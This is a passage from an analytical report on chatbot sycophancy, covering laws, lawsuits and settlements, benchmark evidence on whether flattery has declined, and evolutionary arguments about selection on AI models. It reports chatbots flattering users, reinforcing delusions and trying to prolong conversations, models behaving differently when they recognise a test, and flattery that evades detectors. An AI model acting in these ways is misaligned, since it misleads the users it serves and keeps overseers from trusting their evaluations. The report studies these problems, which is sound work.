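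The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national consumer protection law, is investigating too. For a study in September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test companion chatbots and make money from engagement. In October 2026 CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law and asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later that month that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and force it to change the design of its models. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law through flattery.

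### Rules about companionship and manipulation

Some newer laws deal directly with relationship-seeking behaviour or manipulation:

| Rule | Who must comply | Main duties | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Operators of human-like chatbots that can sustain a relationship and meet users' social needs | Disclose that the chatbot is AI if users could mistake it for a person; publish a suicide-prevention protocol; remind known minors to take a break every three hours and protect them from sexual content | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
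| New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025 | Operators of AI companions that remember users, ask unprompted emotional questions and sustain personal conversations | Tell users at the start, and every three hours in long conversations, that they are not talking to a human; detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services | Up to $15,000 a day, in a case brought by the attorney general |
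| China's interim measures on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026 | Providers that offer the Chinese public emotional interaction with a simulated personality | Do not aim to make users dependent or control them psychologically; remind users to pause after two hours; protect minors and respond to crises | Warnings, orders to make changes and, in serious cases, suspension of the service |
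| Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025 | Companies that supply or use AI systems in the EU | Do not use manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit vulnerabilities such as age, in ways that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm | For manipulation, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

The two American laws mostly require disclosure and a response to crises. An earlier version of SB 243 would have restricted rewards that arrive at unpredictable intervals to keep people using a chatbot, but legislators removed that provision. A chatbot could obey both laws and still tell the bread seller that a business losing £1 on every loaf was a brilliant idea. A reminder that the chatbot is not human does not warn users about flattery, and even an explicit warning left some risk in Chandra and colleagues' model.

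China's measures come closer to regulating flattery, because they address what a product is designed to do. They would cover a companion app built to make users emotionally dependent. They would be harder to apply to an office assistant that agrees too readily, since it may have no simulated personality and its developers may not have intended the behavior.

Penalties vary widely. New York's maximum is about $5.5 million a year for a continuous violation, which is tiny next to OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $40 billion. The EU's maximum, 7% of revenue, would be about $2.8 billion. But European regulators would have to show that a manipulative or deceptive technique impaired people's decisions and caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm. Lawyers could dispute whether that covers flattery that emerged from training without anyone intending it.

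Under SB 243, a company that committed one violation against each of a million users could owe $1 billion at the minimum rate of $1,000 per violation, although each user would have to show an injury.

### The Meta settlement

The closest precedent for penalising engagement comes from social media. On 26 August 2026, Meta agreed to settle claims by 52 attorneys general that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by young people and had misled the public about the risks. China Daily's *Meta to pay $18b to settle states' teen safety lawsuit* (2026) reports that Meta did not admit wrongdoing. The settlement needed a court's approval.

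The headline figure was $18 billion. Meta (2026) said it would pay about $12.7 billion of that over ten years, and the other $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopted similar restrictions and each paid a matching amount. The states put the maximum at about $17 billion.

Meta also agreed to change its products. Teenagers get a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and prompts after every 15 minutes of continuous use. Only a parent can lift the daily limit. An independent auditor will check that Meta complies. These terms restrict engagement directly, so Meta can no longer profit from keeping a teenager on these apps for a third hour unless a parent agrees.

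A similar settlement could require a chatbot company to limit teenagers' use or stop manipulative farewells. A limit on flattery would be harder to write into such an agreement, because an auditor can measure two hours of use but would have to judge whether praise goes beyond what the facts warrant.

### Do penalties that arrive late deter?

The states began investigating Meta in 2021 and sued in 2023, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Settlement with Big Tech Giant Meta* (2026). The penalty came about five years after the investigation began, and Meta will pay it over another decade.

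Delay reduces deterrence because a company can earn money from the conduct in the meantime. Suppose flattery earns £100 million a year for five years, and the discount factor is again 0.9. Those profits are worth about £410 million at the start. If the company then pays a penalty in ten equal yearly instalments, each £1 of the penalty is worth 38p at the start. The penalty would have to total about £1.06 billion to cancel the gain, or £2.13 billion if the company expected a 50% chance of escaping it.

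Meta's guaranteed payments average $1.27 billion a year, about 0.6% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Its shares closed up about 1% on the day of the announcement, according to The Malta Independent's *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (2026). Investors may have been relieved to avoid a trial that could have cost the company up to $1.4 trillion, according to an estimate cited in *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement* (Cobb, 2026). The rise therefore doesn't show that the settlement was cheap compared with what Meta had earned from the disputed features. Lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue.

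Companies often act well before they have to pay. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued. Character Technologies stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, two months before it agreed to settle with Garcia. Publicity and political pressure may have mattered as much as the expected damages. Both companies responded by protecting minors, as the plaintiffs and an angry public had demanded, but these changes did not require them to make chatbots less agreeable to adults.

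### Extreme harm and everyday flattery

Courts can deal with harm from a chatbot more easily when it involves a death than when it involves a slightly worse decision. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, an affirming chatbot made people less willing to apologise after a quarrel. Millions of such conversations could damage many friendships, but no single user could easily prove the damage or estimate its monetary value.

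The bread seller would have a clearer loss of £40,000, but would have to show that they relied on the chatbot's praise and would otherwise have kept the money. The legal fees could also exceed the loss. Other users could not easily join the case, because each had a different conversation. A state can act for many people at once under consumer protection law. The October complaints mention poor tax advice and harm to critical thinking, but most of their examples involve physical harm or conduct that could lead to it.

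A company can respond to this pattern by changing its chatbot's behaviour only in dangerous conversations. OpenAI tested a system that gives ChatGPT short safety summaries to help it recognise risks that build up over time, mainly self-harm and harm to others. In everyday chats, replies remained broadly the same and users showed no meaningful preference for either version. OpenAI could reduce its greatest legal risk without giving up anything users liked. This is good for people in crisis, but everyday flattery remains as profitable as it was.

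Minors receive more protection partly because legislators already accept stricter rules for them. A company can comply by offering teenagers a cautious product and adults a warmer one. It loses some engagement from teenagers, but adults, who pay for most subscriptions, keep the version they prefer.

### Why ask for rules that bind everyone?

OpenAI answered the eight states by calling for policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". Meta likewise urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt its new limits. One possible reason is that competitors share a reputation.

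The economist Jean Tirole analysed this problem in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996). When outsiders cannot see each member's past conduct clearly, they judge members partly by the group's record. If they distrust the whole group, a member gains little from staying honest. New members inherit this distrust, so bad conduct can continue long after the people who started it have left.

Suppose five AI companies of equal size could each earn £30 million by flattering users, but each one that did so would cause a scandal costing £100 million in lost business. If customers knew which company was responsible, that company would lose a net £70 million and have a reason to stop. If customers blamed all chatbots equally, each company would bear £20 million of every scandal, so a single company would gain £10 million by flattering, whatever the others did. But if all five flattered, each would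 earn £30 million and lose £100 million, so a rule that stopped everyone would leave each £70 million better off.

AI companies share a reputation only in part, because customers can tell ChatGPT from Claude. But most users cannot compare how much the two flatter them, and a study that finds sycophancy in all 11 systems it tests may lower trust in chatbots generally. The more customers blame the whole industry, the less a company gains by being more honest than its rivals.

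Meta gave a different reason for wanting common rules, saying that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. If only one chatbot company reduced flattery, it could likewise lose users to a warmer rival. A company already facing restrictions could also favour common rules for a less public-spirited reason, which is that it wants its competitors to face the same restrictions. OpenAI's statement, made in reply to a lawsuit, does not show which of these reasons mattered to the company.

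Meta's settlement puts pressure on companies that did not sign it. Calvert, an expert quoted in Scientific American, thinks TikTok and YouTube have "every incentive to join" because the states might otherwise sue them. If they join, Meta must pay the further $5.3 billion and accept a limit of one hour per app, but it will no longer risk losing teenagers to less restricted rivals.

Rules that apply to every company affect the two-company example differently from the loss of customers. A law that costs every company the same amount, whether or not its chatbot flatters, gives honest companies no advantage. A fine that rises with the amount of flattery does give them an advantage, and increases the penalty *c*. A law that makes every company test for flattery and block the worst variants reduces the bonus *b* within each company, much as policing does.

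The last kind of law could reduce flattery even if all the leading chatbots flattered about equally, a situation in which competition between companies can do almost nothing. Flattery could fall across all of them without any company losing market share. That would show that legislators can suppress flattery, but not that customers punish the companies that flatter most.

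## Has the behaviour declined?

If pressure on companies holds flattery back, outsiders should be able to see the effects. Chatbots should flatter less after a public scandal. Companies that depend on business contracts should sell models that flatter less than those from companies that depend on consumers, and a company that serves both should flatter its business customers less. The flattery that remains should also be harder to notice, since a company loses little from flattery that nobody reports.

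### Warmer, but not more agreeable

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann looked for a trend across 54 models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. For each of their 30 decision tasks, they sent every model two opening messages, 60 in all, with the user leaning a different way in each. Claude Sonnet 4 then counted the points in each reply that supported the user's leaning and those that opposed it.

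Every model gave more supporting points than opposing ones. The first few models were moderately less sycophantic than later ones. Sycophancy has risen slightly since 2024, but a trend that large would appear by chance about one time in seven if nothing had changed. At that rate of increase, models would take ten years to become as sycophantic as the exaggerated chatbot in the experiment.

These results show neither a rapid increase nor the decline one would expect after the GPT-4o scandal of April 2025. The analysis counts every model equally, however many people use it, so a drop at one company might not show up in the average.

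Relationship-seeking behaviour increased. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 the same 100 prompts, and GPT-4.1 scored the replies for this behaviour from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year, with an uncertainty range of 0.69 to 1.21.

Both findings can be true, because a chatbot can become friendlier without taking the user's side more often. An older chatbot might tell the bread seller plainly that every loaf loses £1. A newer one might say it had been looking forward to hearing about the bakery, tell a story about a loaf it once burnt, and then give the same figure. The second reply does more to build a relationship with the user, but its balance of points for and against the plan is the same. The studies also cover different periods, so part of the rise that Kirk and colleagues found may have happened in 2023, before the period in which Conlon and Schwardmann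 found no significant trend.

Still, warmth and agreement are partly linked. When Kirk and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-70B from cold (λ = −1.5) to very warm (λ = 1.5), its score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9% to 88.6%, or about 17 points per unit of λ. Each unit also raised its relationship-seeking score by 2.39 points, so a rise of 0.95 points a year corresponds to about 0.4 units. If warmth affected every company's models this way, sycophancy would have risen by roughly 7 points a year. Conlon and Schwardmann found no rise of that size, although they used a different test. Developers may have made their models warmer while separately training them not to give in, or the link may be weaker in models other than Llama.

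The rise in warmth may also stop without any pressure on companies. The typical model of 2025 corresponded to a λ of about 0.3, and users in the four-week trial liked 0.5 best. If λ kept rising by 0.4 a year, the typical model would reach that level in about six months, and further warmth would then lower approval.

### From GPT-4o to GPT-5

Averages across many companies can't show how one company responded to its own scandal. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the model that replaced it. They took 14 opening messages about conspiracy theories, mania, psychosis and pseudo-science from an existing test. They used each message with both models, in ChatGPT's ordinary chat window and through the API, for a total of 56 conversations. Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, played the user for 20 turns in each.

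Two research assistants marked each reply for harmful behaviour, such as sycophancy or reinforcing a delusion, and for helpful behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. They rated each instance's strength from 1 to 3. In the chat window, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, weighted by strength. GPT-5 also pushed back more, but still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn and flattered more often than it pushed back.

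The two models suggested outside help about equally often in the chat window, but at different times. GPT-4o did so most often around the fourth turn and less often after that, while GPT-5 did so more often as the conversation went on, which is when a user whose delusion is deepening needs help more. In one conversation, though, the simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then kept typing while reporting an ambulance ride and arrival at hospital, and GPT-5 responded as if this were plausible.

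In the API, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour as in the chat window, whereas GPT-5 showed less. GPT-4o may have behaved better in the chat window because OpenAI began passing some sensitive conversations to other models in September 2025. A researcher who tested only the API would have overestimated how much ChatGPT improved between the two models.

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from early October with results on the same 14 openings from mid-August, just after GPT-5's launch. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times more harmful than helpful behaviour. By October, the ratio had reversed. GPT-4o scored about the same in both months, so a change in the testing method probably doesn't explain the reversal. OpenAI had updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October, and the company compared the new version with August's using new tests for emotional reliance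 and mental health.

This timing weakens the idea that ridicule in April was enough to fix the problem. The version of GPT-5 that appeared more than three months later still did badly in conversations about delusions, and the large improvement came after the Raine family's lawsuit and a summer of press reports about users in crisis. The improvement is large enough to take seriously, but its exact size is uncertain because there were only 14 conversations in each setting, an AI played the user, and the two human graders agreed only moderately.

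### Do companies that sell to businesses flatter less?

Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses, so its models should be among the least flattering, and by its own measurements they are. *Anthropic sycophancy reduction metrics for Claude 4.5 model family* (2026), a summary of an Anthropic post about users' wellbeing, reports that Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower than the earlier Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and encouragement of users' delusions. They also did better than all the other leading models in a November 2025 comparison using Petri, Anthropic's testing tool, in which one AI model converses with the model under test and another scores the transcripts. Petri is open source, so other researchers can repeat the comparison.

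Anthropic released Opus 4.1 in August 2025 and all three newer models by the end of November. The company's dependence on business customers could not have changed enough in those four months to explain such a large drop. That dependence may be why Anthropic wanted less flattery, but something else, such as a better training method or the attention to flattery that followed GPT-4o, must explain the timing.

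Tests by other people show a less clear pattern. In Spiral-Bench, the source of Kirgis and colleagues' opening messages, the researcher Sam Paech ran 30 conversations between each model and an impressionable simulated user. The Decoder reported that GPT-5 and o3 scored best, with over 86 points. Both were made by OpenAI, which then earned most of its revenue from consumers. DeepSeek-R1-0528, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 22.4. GPT-5's high score probably belongs to a different version from the one, also called GPT-5, that did so badly in the August conversations.

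GPT-5 also graded the replies in Spiral-Bench, which might have helped OpenAI's models. Kirgis and colleagues checked for this kind of bias in their own study, and their main results were the same with human graders. Some independent evidence also supports o3's score. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in summer 2025, Anthropic reported some degree of sycophancy in every model from both companies except o3.

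Models from one company can differ in sycophancy as much as models from rival companies. Wizwand's *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100* lists results from April 2026 on a test of whether a model abandons its position when a user keeps arguing. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had a sycophancy rate of 58% and its Llama 4 Scout 16%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had 68% and its Gemini 3 Pro 53%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a lower rate than all of these, as the prediction about business revenue would suggest. But a customer who switched companies could easily get more flattery, depending on the model. As in the two-company example, competition between companies can do little to reduce flattery when most of the variation is within each company.

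In the same list, GPT-5.2 has a rate of 53% and GPT-4o has 34%. The newer model was therefore more sycophantic, the opposite of what Kirgis and colleagues found for GPT-5. With 100 cases for each model, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The GPT-4o in the list may be a version from before the flattering updates, since OpenAI kept dated versions available. Or GPT-5.2 may be better at calming a delusional user than at maintaining its position in an argument.

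Other tests conflict just as sharply. Ye and colleagues point out that Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on one benchmark, SycEval, and the least on another, ELEPHANT. SycEval measures whether a model gives way when a user disputes a fact, while ELEPHANT measures how far it validates people who ask for personal advice and accepts their framing of a problem. Both rankings may be right, because a model could abandon a correct calculation when challenged and still tell a user that they had treated a friend badly.

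The choice of test also affects whether a company appears to have improved, and a company that wants to reassure its customers can usually find a test on which it does well. OpenAI reported that it had reduced sycophancy in GPT-5, but Ye and colleagues note that GPT-5 remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT.

Developers report different kinds of improvement in their newest models. Anthropic reported markedly less sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, describes user wellbeing results broadly comparable to those of Opus 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents those models as tools for the hardest technical problems. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra replies more safely to harmful requests and protects users under 18 more consistently, but neither result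 measures whether the model agrees with an adult's bad plan. No public test appears to put the same sycophancy questions to Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so nobody outside the companies can say which of the current leading models flatters least.

### Business and consumer versions of the same model

Comparing two products from one company avoids some of these problems, because the same people train both. In Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, the API version was worse than the consumer version for GPT-4o but better for GPT-5, so neither businesses, which use the API, nor consumers had a consistent advantage.

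This is only a rough test of the prediction, since the API versions Conlon and Schwardmann used exist to let researchers reproduce ChatGPT. A bank that wanted a stable model would probably have chosen a different one. For everyday decisions, they also collected replies from ChatGPT itself and found them similar to those of their default chatbot, which ran through the API. That similarity gives no reason to think businesses were getting franker advice.

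Consumers were clearly better protected in one respect, because GPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times as often in the chat window as through the API. This is the opposite of the predicted order, but it makes sense if OpenAI was mainly worried about lawsuits, since the people most likely to be harmed in a crisis were talking to ChatGPT directly. A company building a wellbeing app on the API would have had to add its own safeguards.

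Business customers also write their own instructions for the model, so a law firm can ask for blunt criticism and a dating app can ask for charm. The amount of flattery in a business product therefore depends partly on what the customer wants to sell to its own users. A fair comparison would repeatedly test the business and consumer versions on the same days, with the same instructions and questions.

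### Companion apps

Some companies sell AI companionship. Character.AI and Replika let users talk to characters that remember them and act as friends or partners. In July 2025 xAI added animated companions to its Grok app, including Ani, a character that becomes more intimate as the user's affection score rises.

The prediction about revenue fits the results of De Freitas and colleagues' study of farewells, though the study is not a demanding test of it. Replika tried to keep the user talking in 31% of its replies and Character.AI in 26.5%, while Flourish, the wellbeing app, never did. All three deal mainly with individuals, so business contracts cannot explain the difference. A wellbeing app has more to lose if people think it manipulates its users, but its designers may also have had different aims.

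Most of the people in Kirk and colleagues' trial who had turned to AI for company used general-purpose chatbots, so the rising warmth of those products probably affects more people than anything Replika does. But the model comparisons leave out companion apps, so they could miss an increase in the flattery users receive. Suppose general chatbots handle 95% of all chats and flatter in 20% of them, while companion apps handle 5% and flatter in 60%. The overall rate is 22%. If general chatbots cut their rate to 15% but companion apps grow to 20% of chats, the overall rate rises to 24%, although no product has become more flattering. Pressure on the large developers could contribute to this shift if users who miss the old warmth look for it elsewhere. Few of GPT-4o's protesters talked about moving to another service, so the shift is possible but not established.

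### Has flattery become harder to notice?

After OpenAI withdrew HH, Esben Kran, who leads the research group Apart Research, said he feared companies would learn to build the same flattery more competently, so that the public would not notice it next time. Kran helped develop DarkBench, a test for manipulative behaviour in chatbots. The outcome he feared could happen even if nobody planned a deception, because training against flattery tends to leave the kind that detectors miss.

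The best available evidence does not show that companies have replaced open praise with selective evidence. Conlon and Schwardmann scored their 54 models on the balance of supporting and opposing points, agreement with the user, and flattering language. Such a shift should have made the language less flattering and the balance of points more one-sided. Neither flattering language nor agreement showed a significant trend, and the balance of points has hardly changed since 2024. However, the study covered only each model's first reply to questions about decisions, and subtle flattery may develop over a longer conversation.

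Their experiment also suggests that the subtle kind matters more. The balance of points in a conversation predicted people's final choices better than agreement did, and flattering language predicted them least. If a company removed the compliments but kept the one-sided evidence, it would avoid most of the ridicule, but its product would still have most of its effect on users' decisions.

Researchers would find it hard to detect such a change because most study the obvious forms. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 covered models openly giving way on checkable facts. Only 11 covered models carrying on without correcting a user's mistake, and only one covered models lowering their standards to suit the user without praising the user. (A paper could count in more than one category.) There are no long-term measurements that could show whether these quieter forms have become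 more common.

Subtle flattery also existed before companies had much reason to hide it. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, GPT-4o told a user who was suspicious of vaccines, "You're not imagining a conspiracy—you're mapping a structural blind spot." It then offered to write a fictional whistleblower's memo about the supposed scheme. The compliment sounds like analysis, but GPT-4o was already notorious for cruder praise, so finding similar sentences in a newer model would not prove Kran right.

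Training against flattery can also make a model too negative. Anthropic reported that sycophancy fell in Claude Sonnet 5, but that "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising, rose slightly. Users easily notice and dislike these replies, so they press the company to restore some of the warmth.

Flattery might also disappear from tests while continuing in ordinary use, if models behave differently when they recognise a test. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's figures for this. A judge concluded that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice in 43% of the audit conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32% of those with Opus 5. According to cheema, Anthropic says little about how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in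 which direction.

Recognising tests could considerably lower a model's sycophancy score. Suppose a model flatters in 10% of ordinary conversations but only 2% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 43% of the test conversations, its measured rate will be 6.6%. A later version that flatters just as much in ordinary use but recognises 80% of tests would score 3.6%, and the company would report that flattery had almost halved.

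### Better training, changed taste or reputation?

Even a clear decline would not show that companies had acted to protect their reputations. Engineers may have found better training methods, such as choosing teacher models that defer less to users. Users' taste may also have changed, perhaps because people learned to recognise flattery from the jokes about GPT-4o. In that case users would prefer a less flattering model in the company's own tests, and the company would have reason to release it without pressure from reputation or regulation.

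These causes overlapped in 2025. Between April and October OpenAI faced ridicule, reports of users with delusions and a lawsuit, while its staff built new tests and released a new model. Anthropic's models improved that autumn without a comparable scandal. However, Anthropic is a poor control group for judging the effect of OpenAI's scandal, because it had watched what happened to OpenAI and may have acted to avoid the same treatment.

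An experiment could separate the causes, though not with a handful of leading developers. Many smaller companies sell chatbots built on other companies' models. Researchers could measure flattery in 60 of these products, publish the scores of 30 chosen at random, and keep the other 30 private for six months before measuring all of them again. At both times, they would also ask a fresh group of users to rate one old, flattering model that nobody had changed. The explanations predict different results:

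| Main cause of a decline | Products with published scores | Products with private scores | Users' ratings of the unchanged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better training | Less flattery | Equally large fall | Stay the same |
| Changed taste | Less flattery | Equally large fall | Fall |
| Concern for reputation | Less flattery | Smaller fall or none | Stay the same |

Suppose flattery fell from 40% to 28% of replies in products with published scores, and from 40% to 36% in the others. Publication would then account for 8 of the 12 percentage points, and better training or changed taste for the other 4. The 8 points would be a cautious estimate, because companies with private scores might also reduce flattery for fear of being exposed later.

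The researchers could test Kran's worry at the same time by using a second, secret set of questions to check for omissions, softened criticism and one-sided evidence. If the products with published scores improved on the public test but not on the secret one, their makers would have reduced only the flattery that people could see.

For the largest developers, the most useful evidence is in their own launch records. If better training explains a decline, candidate models should already flatter less when they reach user tests, and the company should seldom have to reject one that users liked. If policing explains it, managers should have rejected flattering candidates that won those tests. By OpenAI's account, HH was one such candidate, and managers chose to launch it.

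## Is this really multilevel selection?

OpenAI's leaders had seen the test results and heard the testers' doubts when they decided to launch HH. A sceptic could say that ordinary management explains the whole episode, and that comparing it to cancer cells or defective mitochondria adds no further explanation.

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the usual conditions for natural selection in 1970: variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) argues that AI models already meet these conditions because they differ, developers can copy them, and developers are more likely to reuse the ones that perform well.

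In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's minimal conditions but think this tells us little. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, such as how faithfully parents pass on their traits and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Empires are a marginal case because they grow and shrink without producing clear offspring.

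### What do successors inherit?

| Where selection happens | What varies | What carries over | Main difference from biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Possible replies | Adjusted weights | One model changes; replies have no offspring |
| User tests | Candidate models | The winner's weights, data and training recipe | Engineers design the variation and can restore old versions |
| Competition among companies | Products and launch policies | Customers, money and recipes that rivals imitate | Companies grow and shrink but seldom have offspring |

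When a living cell copies its DNA, it makes at most about one error per ten billion letters, and these errors are a source of new variation. Copies of a chatbot's weights are practically identical, so new variation comes from engineers, who often know roughly what effect a change will have. Extinct species have no backup, but engineers can bring back a variant they have withdrawn, as OpenAI did with GG and later with GPT-4o.

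In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, the biologist Paul Rainey describes current language models as having "persistence without descent". Developers retrain and update a system and keep the improvements it has acquired. Rainey compares this to Lamarckian inheritance, the old idea that animals pass on traits they acquire during life, and calls it non-Darwinian.

Selection for flattery can still have lasting effects if new models tend to resemble the ones that users liked. Animal breeders estimate such effects by multiplying how far the selected parents exceed the average by the share of that difference their offspring keep. Suppose a company launches a candidate that flatters 10 percentage points more often than the average candidate. If its successors keep 30% of that difference, the next generation starts 3 points above that average. If they keep none, users' votes have changed only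 that one product.

The real share is unknown. OLMo-3 learned its tendency to give in from a larger model's replies, so the trait can pass from one model to another. But Meta's two Llama 4 models differed widely on the same test, so a shared origin may not predict well how much a model flatters.

### Can a handful of companies undergo selection?

Only a few companies develop the leading chatbots, and they rarely go out of business. Rainey observes that businesses vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. He thinks AI could change this if a company encoded its routines, knowledge and decision-making methods in software that others could copy into a new organisation. The new organisation might then resemble the original closely enough for selection to act on whole businesses. No leading AI company reproduces this way today.

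With so few companies, chance can also look like selection. If researchers compared flattery with growth at five companies, they would need a correlation of about 0.88, positive or negative, to reach the usual standard for statistical significance. With 50 companies, 0.28 would be enough. Growth depends on many things besides flattery, such as Google's control of Android or the success of Anthropic's coding tool.

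Multilevel selection 1 avoids part of this objection because it counts variants, not companies, and so doesn't require companies to have offspring. If a company with a frank chatbot gains customers, it runs more copies of that chatbot, and frankness becomes more common. This is still a marginal case by Godfrey-Smith's standards, but the two-level Price equation applies to it.

Harré extends that equation to companies that use AI rather than sell it. He gives people and AI agents separate within-company terms and adds terms for how the success of one group varies with the performance of the other. For a chatbot developer, such a term could measure whether managers who launch popular models get promoted. Harré treats a company's routines as roughly like genes, although companies also learn routines from one another. He uses covariances because they require no assumption about causes, so his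 equation can describe selection by managers or by nature but cannot show which of them reduced flattery.

### Copying between companies

Boudry and Friederich point out that rivals borrow each other's ideas, especially when some developers publish their models. This mixes the lines of descent and reduces the differences between companies that selection among them depends on. In the two-company example, flattery was at 80% in one company and 20% in the other, and the shared penalty *c* had to exceed 0.278 for flattery to decline. If each company replaced a quarter of its variants with copies of the other's, the shares would become 65% and 35%, and the penalty would have to exceed 1.11, four times as much.

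In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in simulated communities of people. Each person tried to learn a skill from the best performer around them. Some used AI for suggestions and did most of the work themselves, while others let AI produce most of the result. Leaving the work to AI raised the average result more but made results more alike, which left fewer outstanding people for the next generation to learn from. In one comparison, populations that used AI only for suggestions started behind and took the lead after 18 generations.

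When everyone could copy everyone else, people imitated whoever was doing better at the time, and the strategy of leaving the work to AI took over. Using AI for suggestions could win when the population was split into groups whose members mostly copied one another. In repeated runs, this usually required more than about 90% of contacts to be within the group.

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their model lacks strong empirical support, and its groups are communities of users, not AI companies. But the model shows how a practice with delayed benefits can need protection from imitation. If a company's frank chatbot needed a year to earn trust, managers who copied a rival's more popular manner after a month would lose that benefit. Zhong and colleagues recommend preserving boundaries between organisations and encouraging a variety of models.

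### Domestication

A dog's owner decides whether it breeds, so a dog that bites people may leave no descendants, while a wolf that bites people may leave many. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction, and they place AI in this category. GPT-5 exists because people decided what to develop, approve and release, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and made altered copies of itself.

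They are answering the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argued that competition would favour selfish and power-seeking AI. They reply that blind selection tends to produce selfish creatures, whereas selection by people produces whatever those people choose. That may still be dangerous, since people have bred fighting dogs as well as gentle ones.

Domestication can easily account for flattery. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* says companies, regulators and consumers press for obedient and helpful systems, "even to the point of being annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic". Boudry and Friederich also explain why crediting the variant with a strategy adds little. Saying that people like floppy ears and breed dogs that have them is simpler than saying that a cocker spaniel's genes manipulate people by giving the dog floppy ears.

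However, deliberate breeding and multilevel selection are compatible. Muir bred his hens deliberately, and he still had to choose between selecting the best individual layers and the best cages. Similarly, a chatbot company can choose to judge a model by users' immediate reactions or by its effect on the whole business over several years.

People can also select for results they never intended. Charles Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder pursues a goal, from unconscious selection. *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection”* describes the unconscious kind as slow, without a specific goal and, in Darwin's view, fundamental to the history of domestication. A ChatGPT user who picks the more pleasant of two replies wants a good answer that day, but millions of such choices can make the next model more flattering without any of those users intending it.

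In *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (Marginal Revolution, March 2026), the economist Tyler Cowen argued that a model "reproduces" when a satisfied customer buys the next generation and helps fund its development. This rewards usefulness and sycophancy. He considered these pressures relatively benign and worried more about military buyers, who would favour obedience and might give bad orders.

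Cowen contrasts this with human mating, where a preference for unfaithful men can harm the women who have it and still spread through their sons, who are unfaithful too. He sees nothing comparable in AI. But flattery is similar in one respect, because a chatbot can spread by pleasing customers whom it harms. The bread seller might happily renew a subscription before seeing the loss in the accounts. Consumer choice is benign only to the extent that customers' satisfaction reflects their interests, and in personal advice it often may not.

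### Can selection escape control?

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry gave a more alarming view in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. In their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and control erodes. They argue that in ecosystems even very simple replicators evolve cheating, parasitism and deception.

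They also doubt that the history of farming is reassuring. In the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they point out that breeders selected animals for traits that did not make them harder to control, whereas developers select AI for intelligence. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control.

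Part of the warning applies to flattery even while people remain in charge. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that imperfect control selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. If a flattery detector misses answers that flatter users by presenting evidence selectively, training can favor those answers. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone or copying itself.

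A company also cannot fully inspect what it has bred. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that developers will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to find. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders always worked this way until they could alter genes directly. That is true but only partly reassuring, since Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that turned poisonous because breeders did not understand the plants' genetics. A chatbot that gives harmful encouragement to 2% of its users could likewise pass a test based on averages.

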